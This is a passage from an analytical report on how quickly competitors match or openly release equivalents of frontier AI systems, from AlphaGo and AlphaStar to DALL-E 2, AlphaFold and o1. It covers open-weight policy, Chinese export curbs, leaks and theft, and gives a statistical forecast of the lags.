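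Real figures give a similar result. Epoch AI's average public lag for early 2026 was four months, and Cloutier and colleagues estimated that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5. Followers hold models back too. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model on 16 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Adding 114 days to the public lag and subtracting 11 gives a little over seven months. That is probably too high, because Moonshot must have finished training K3 some time before the launch and Anthropic was unusually cautious with Mythos.

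The lag looks longer still if counted from the first internal evidence that an idea works. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident about reasoning training in mid-2023, more than a year before o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 came about a year and a half after those results, compared with four months after o1-preview. The longer figure is closer to OpenAI's head start on the idea. It doesn't measure the lag for o1's level of ability, because OpenAI didn't yet have a model that good in 2023. The two-year figure for Go also leaves out DeepMind's private work on AlphaGo before it played Lee Sedol.

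Keeping a model internal should slow followers, who can't train on its outputs, while the leader can use it to write code and generate data for the next model. But followers can still learn that a result is possible. Every other developer has learned from the Riemann proof that a language model can help solve a problem of that difficulty, much as Tencent and Facebook learned from AlphaGo's victory that superhuman Go was within reach.

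A company can also release a model and withhold one of its abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. A follower that matched the public version would still have trailed OpenAI in cybersecurity.

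Safety concerns may make such delays more common. Mills reported that employees and researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, or whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI told her that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back". If the leaders stop training, their capabilities will stay fixed and followers can catch up, as they did in Go. If the leaders keep training but stop releasing, the public lag will shrink in the same way while the gap between the developers grows, and outsiders may struggle to tell which is happening.

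### Why developers release weights

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The developer can still keep its next model closed, because it decides whether to release weights each time it develops a new model.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. They argue that open weights let outside researchers inspect a model's parameters, hospitals or banks run it without sending private data elsewhere, speakers of less common languages adapt it, and smaller companies compete. Z.ai has an interest in making this case, but both organisations also acknowledge that users can strip out a model's safety training and that developers can't see how people use it.

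A company that trails the leaders has an additional commercial reason to publish its weights. Customers who will pay for the best model would buy a rival's anyway, so the follower gives up less income than a leader, which would be giving away its most valuable product. A free download may also attract users who would never have tried the follower's paid service. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that American companies have security reasons to keep their models closed, namely the risks of the more general AI they hope to build and the technology's importance to the US military.

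The release of gpt-oss-120b fits this pattern. OpenAI published its weights on 5 August 2025, two days before releasing GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141, GPT-5 scores 150, and OpenAI's o3-mini, from about six months earlier, scores 142. OpenAI therefore chose to give away a model weaker than its best closed one and roughly as capable as one it had been selling half a year before.

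American companies have taken up Chinese open models widely enough to worry Congress. On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report. Over seven months, their committees had gathered documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The chairmen concluded that companies adopted the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and near the frontier in performance, and that no American open-weight model competed on both price and performance.

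They called open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and said state investors were helping developers survive heavy losses. If they are right, the supply of open weights depends partly on Beijing's policy and could change with it.

The chairmen also wrote that Americans could no longer assume that Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. Their evidence was Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, but those two models are five months apart, which is hardly different from six. The report is better evidence of demand for Chinese models than of a change in the lag.

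### Signs of closing

Developers in both countries have recently kept strong models closed, including Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

The Chinese government may go further. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, summarising the Financial Times, describes one proposal under which foreigners could no longer download the weights of the most advanced Chinese models but could still use them online.

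Some developers are also starting to charge for models that anyone can still download. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free") argued in September that Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax were starting to use their open licences to collect money. Goldman Sachs expected that Chinese labs could charge cloud companies for hosting their models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Such fees would affect large businesses more than criminals or hobbyists, who can ignore a licence.

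Other developers have moved towards openness. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has begun releasing weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Moonshot published K3's weights within three weeks of the reports about Beijing's plans. In August, Alibaba said it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). In the United States, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Nvidia has launched open models, Mark Zuckerberg has called for lower barriers to them, and the White House left them out of its AI framework. By December 2026, developers had closed individual models but had not generally retreated from open weights.

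If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights that month, the open-weight lag would not change on the first day, because people would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag would then grow by a day each day until someone else released a better model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro. If that gap lasted, a permanent Chinese withdrawal would add about three months to the lag for anyone who wants their own copy of the weights.

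### Leaks, theft and job changes

Nothing on record suggests that theft or former DeepMind employees helped Fine Art, Golaxy or ELF OpenGo. Facebook had little reason to look for DeepMind's secrets, because DeepMind had published the method in *Nature*.

When a lab keeps its methods secret, competitors have more reason to steal them or to hire people who know them. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood alleged that China was running a state-backed campaign "to extract and steal American AI technology", and put Chinese models about seven months behind. He did not estimate how much further behind they would be without theft. Nobody else seems to have a good estimate either, because those who successfully steal methods don't disclose what they took.

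How much a leak helps competitors depends on what it reveals. Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak in March 2026 exposed Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos, which described the model as "far ahead" of all others in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview followed 12 days later, so the leak gave competitors little advance notice of what the model could do.

A leaked training method would help a follower more, but it could remove only the delay caused by secrecy, which was roughly two to six months judging by GPT-3 and o1. Stolen weights would remove the entire wait for that model, and the thief could have it before the public if the developer had not yet released it.

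## What other AI systems show, and how much one case can prove

Go had a simulator, a clear winner in each game and a published method, so the Go record alone can't show which of these mattered to the spread of superhuman play. Other AI systems had only some of these features. Comparing them helps separate the causes and shows how much the lag varies between systems.

### AlphaStar and its followers

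StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources and build armies. Each player controls one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and sees only the parts of the map near their own forces. DeepMind's program for the game, AlphaStar, had much in common with AlphaGo. A computer could run any number of games and identify the winner, and the training compute was on the scale of AlphaGo Zero's.

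Learning the game was harder, though. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that only plays itself may cycle through them without improving. DeepMind therefore trained a "League" in which some agents tried to beat everyone and others looked for those agents' weaknesses. An agent also has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and DeepMind thought an agent without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding good strategies. AlphaStar therefore started by imitating human games, which alone made it better than 84% of active players. Followers could start the same way, because Blizzard, the game's publisher, had released a large collection of human games.

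DeepMind (2019) announced the first version of AlphaStar on 24 January 2019, after it had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), published that October, described a version that played all three races with human-like limits on its speed and view of the map. It ranked above 99.8% of active players.

Four later programs came from Chinese companies:

| Program | Date | Best evidence of strength | Main limitation |
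|---|---|---|---|
| SCC (inspir.ai) | June 2020 | Beat two top professionals 2–0 each | Matches with one race on one map |
| TStarBot-X (Tencent), open source | November 2020 | About level with two players from the second-highest league | Neither opponent specialised in its race |
| DI-star (SenseTime), open source | June 2022 | Company reported parity with top professionals | Released agents play only Zerg against Zerg |
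| ROA-Star (Tencent) | 2023 | Won 32 of 60 games against three professionals | Matches with one race on one map |

SCC, a StarCraft II system, came 17 months after the first AlphaStar. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) say in *SCC* that they adopted AlphaStar's main ideas before they knew all the details of its algorithms. Each SCC agent trained on 30 years' worth of play, compared with 200 for each AlphaStar agent. They put SCC's speed at about 400 actions a minute, comparable to top players. Huang, Wu and colleagues dispute this in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, saying that SCC acted far faster than humans can. They conclude that no system that followed AlphaStar, before their own ROA-Star, had reached professional level with human-like speed limits and less computing than AlphaStar. They also write that ROA-Star used "orders of magnitude" less computing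 than AlphaStar, but their figures show only about a fifth as many training steps per second and slightly more processor cores.

The evidence for the open programs is weaker. *TStarBot-X* (2020) notes that its developers could not get an official ranking without Blizzard's permission. SenseTime (2022) announced that DI-star had reached parity with professionals but gave no match scores. The project's own description, copied by Ecosyste.ms, rates the downloadable agent at "master or grandmaster", the top two leagues. If DI-star counts as equal to the first AlphaStar, the open lag was 41 months, compared with 26 for Go. No open program on record has matched the October version across all three races.

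SCC's 17-month lag falls between the two estimates for Tencent's Fine Art in Go, about 12 and 22 months, so private followers were about as quick in both games. The lag before an open release was longer in StarCraft, partly because no company with a professional-level program chose to release it as early as Facebook released its Go program.

### OpenAI Five, which nobody seems to have copied

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes.

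No one outside OpenAI is known to have matched OpenAI Five at Dota 2. The compute required can't be the whole explanation. Training OpenAI Five took 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations, which is less than Facebook used on the second ELF OpenGo network. OpenAI then trained a new version from scratch with about a fifth of that compute, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. OpenAI described both runs in a paper that followers could have read.

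Dota 2 is less convenient than Go for training an AI, even though both games have a clear winner. OpenAI ran its training games at about half normal speed, so a single game could take up to two hours. Valve, which owns the game, also keeps changing the rules, and OpenAI had to move its program to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. OpenAI retired the program after that match, as DeepMind had retired AlphaGo, and few companies had a reason to spend months rebuilding OpenAI's program.

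Tencent did have a reason to build something similar for *Honor of Kings*, its own mobile game of the same type. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that could play 40 heroes and won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that the game is simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map and shorter matches. The lag is 19 months if Tencent's program counts as an equivalent, but more than seven and a half years so far if only a Dota 2 program counts.

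### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2 turns a written description into a picture. A developer can't generate good training pictures from a set of rules, and no program can reliably judge whether a picture is good. If Go systems were copied quickly because Go has a simulator and a win signal, image generators should have spread slowly.

Image generators spread much faster than Go programs. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 (Kahn, *Move over, Photoshop*, 2022). Stable Diffusion, an open rival, was released to the public 138 days later, on 22 August (Willison, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, 2022). OpenAI had at first limited DALL-E 2 to 200 people, and *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022) shows that the waiting list lasted until September. People could therefore download Stable Diffusion before everyone could use DALL-E 2. They could also run it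 at home, since it used 6.9 gigabytes of memory (Stability AI, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*).

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the developers built on their own earlier research into the same family of methods. They were already close behind when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, as DeepSeek may have been when OpenAI announced o1. The 138 days therefore do not measure how long it took to copy DALL-E 2.

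DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were roughly equal, but testers disagreed about which was better. In *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022), twenty students rated DALL-E 2 higher at drawing faces and the right number of objects, and rated the two about equal at drawing shapes. In *TeTIm-Eval* (2022), about 180 people judged Stable Diffusion more accurate. By the first study's ratings, Stable Diffusion had not fully caught up, so the real lag was longer than 138 days.

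### AlphaFold with and without the code

DeepMind's AlphaFold programs predict the shapes of proteins. The second and third versions make a useful comparison because DeepMind developed both in the same field but released them differently.

AlphaFold 2 won a prediction contest in November 2020, and DeepMind published its code and weights in July 2021. OpenFold, an independent reproduction that others could retrain, took about two years, according to Anderljung and colleagues. AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins attach to drugs and DNA, appeared in May 2024 with a paper and a limited web service but no code. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 four months later, at first for non-commercial use. The company reported a 77% success rate for Chai-1 on a standard test of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT followed in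 November with Boltz-1, which companies could use freely.

The AlphaFold cases do not show that withholding code speeds up copying. Biologists who wanted AlphaFold 2 could download it after about eight months, so few needed a replacement, while those who wanted AlphaFold 3 for drug development could not download it. The developers of Chai-1 and Boltz-1 could also learn from AlphaFold 2's code and from OpenFold, and everyone could train on the same public database of protein structures.

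### Demand, cost and disclosure

The table adds the three language-model cases from earlier. Each lag runs from the first public demonstration to the first comparable system that another developer released for download. The last column gives a rough judgement of how many people wanted a copy.

| System | First open equivalent | Lag in months | Simulator and win signal? | Method published? | Demand |
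|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | ELF OpenGo | 26 | Yes | Yes | Low |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | DI-star | 41 | Yes | Yes | Low |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | None on record | More than 91 | Yes | Yes | Low |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B | 23 | No | Mostly | Unclear at first |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold | 24 | No | Yes, with code | High, but DeepMind met it |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 4.5 | No | Yes | High |
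| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 | 16 | No | No | High |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1 | 4.1 | No | Yes, without code | High |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | Win signal only | No | High |

The three games have the longest lags, although they had the features that sceptics think made Go easy to copy. Simulators clearly helped the teams that tried to make copies, but the lags suggest that having a simulator matters less than whether anyone wants to pay to build a copy and give it away.

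Training compute seems to matter most when the amount is extreme. GPT-4 used far more than GPT-3, and it had the longest lag before others matched it of the systems released since 2022. But nobody copied OpenAI Five, even though it used less than half as much compute as AlphaGo Zero or GPT-3. Disclosure doesn't reliably predict how quickly a system is matched either, since DeepSeek matched o1 on maths within months without knowing OpenAI's method.

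Of the possible explanations, demand and the date fit the table best. The three shortest lags all began in 2022 or later, when more companies had large computing clusters and experienced staff. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference in lags came from demand and how much from the date.

### What counts as an equivalent

Several of these lags change a great deal under another reasonable definition:

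| System | Lag above, in months | Shorter alternative | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 26 | 6.5 | Counts from the AlphaGo Zero paper |
| AlphaStar | 41 | 7.7 | Counts from the October version to SCC |
| GPT-3 | 23 | 7 | Accepts DeepMind's Gopher, which had no public weights |
| AlphaFold 2 | 24 | 7.5 | Accepts DeepMind's own release |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 14 | Accepts DeepSeek-V2's near-tie |

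Stricter definitions lengthen some lags instead. Someone who wants AlphaStar's October abilities in an open program is still waiting.

### Forecasting from Go alone

A simple way to test Go's value as a precedent is to forecast the other lags from Go's. The calculation below is original to this report and uses the eight systems with a known lag in the first of the two tables above.

One forecast gives every system Go's lag of 26 months. The other gives each system the average of the remaining seven, including Go. Averaging the logarithms of the lags treats a forecast that is twice the true lag and one that is half of it as equally wrong:

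forecast = 10^(mean of log₁₀ of the other lags)

| System | Actual lag | Go's forecast is off by a factor of | Average of the other seven | The average is off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 41 | 1.6 | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 24 | 1.1 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 | 23 | 1.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| DALL-E 2 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| o1-preview | 4.3 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 3.5 |
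| AlphaFold 3 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 15.1 | 3.7 |
| Typical error | | 2.5 | | 2.6 |

Both forecasts are poor, and on this measure about equally so. The Go forecast is close for four systems and off by a factor of about six for the other three. The average is rarely close but is never off by more than a factor of four. Averaging the squared errors, which gives large misses more weight, puts the typical error at 3.3 for Go and 2.8 for the average.

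Go's lag predicts the lags of four systems well because they happen to be long too. A forecaster wouldn't know in advance whether the next system would also have a long lag.

One case also changes a forecast very little when the cases differ this much. The other seven systems average 11.6 months, and adding Go raises the average to 12.9, a change of about five weeks. Go's 26 months depended on particular circumstances, such as Facebook's decision to use 2,000 GPUs for two weeks on Go, and the next system's circumstances will differ.

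A forecast from Go alone has to allow for both the Go lag and the new lag differing from the average. The eight lags typically differ from their average by a factor of about 2.6. If that is the normal spread and the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve, a forecast from Go alone would give the new lag a two-in-three chance of falling between roughly 7 and 99 months. Using all eight cases narrows that range to about 5 to 35 months. Without the other cases, a forecaster couldn't calculate a range, because a single lag doesn't show how much lags vary.

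How the lag is defined matters more than which of the two forecasts is used. With the definitions that give shorter lags, Go's forecast falls from 26 months to 6.5, and its typical error falls to a factor of 1.4. The smaller error is less impressive than it looks because these lags mix private systems, open systems and a leader's own release, so they don't all measure the same thing.

### Systems that never reach the list

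OpenAI Five is missing from the calculation because nobody copied it, so it has no lag to enter. Lists like this usually omit uncopied systems, because people compile them from pairs of an original and its copy. The omission makes proliferation look faster and more certain than it is.

Even one such system can matter more than Go. Counting OpenAI Five as if someone had matched it in December 2026, after almost 92 months, raises the average from 12.9 months to 16, and the true average can only be higher. The median is safer because it depends only on OpenAI Five having the longest lag, not on the exact length of that lag. Including OpenAI Five raises the median from about 19 months to 23.

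Recent systems cause a similar distortion. A list made in December 2026 can include a system from June 2026 only if someone matched it within six months, so the newest entries will always have short lags. This can't explain the short lags for DALL-E 2, AlphaFold 3 and o1-preview, which would all be on the list even if matching them had taken two years.

The missing systems matter less for a forecast about frontier language models in general than for one about a narrow ability with few buyers. Many of them probably went uncopied because few people wanted them. Dozens of companies want a better language model, but followers may not bother to reproduce an ability with few buyers even when they could.
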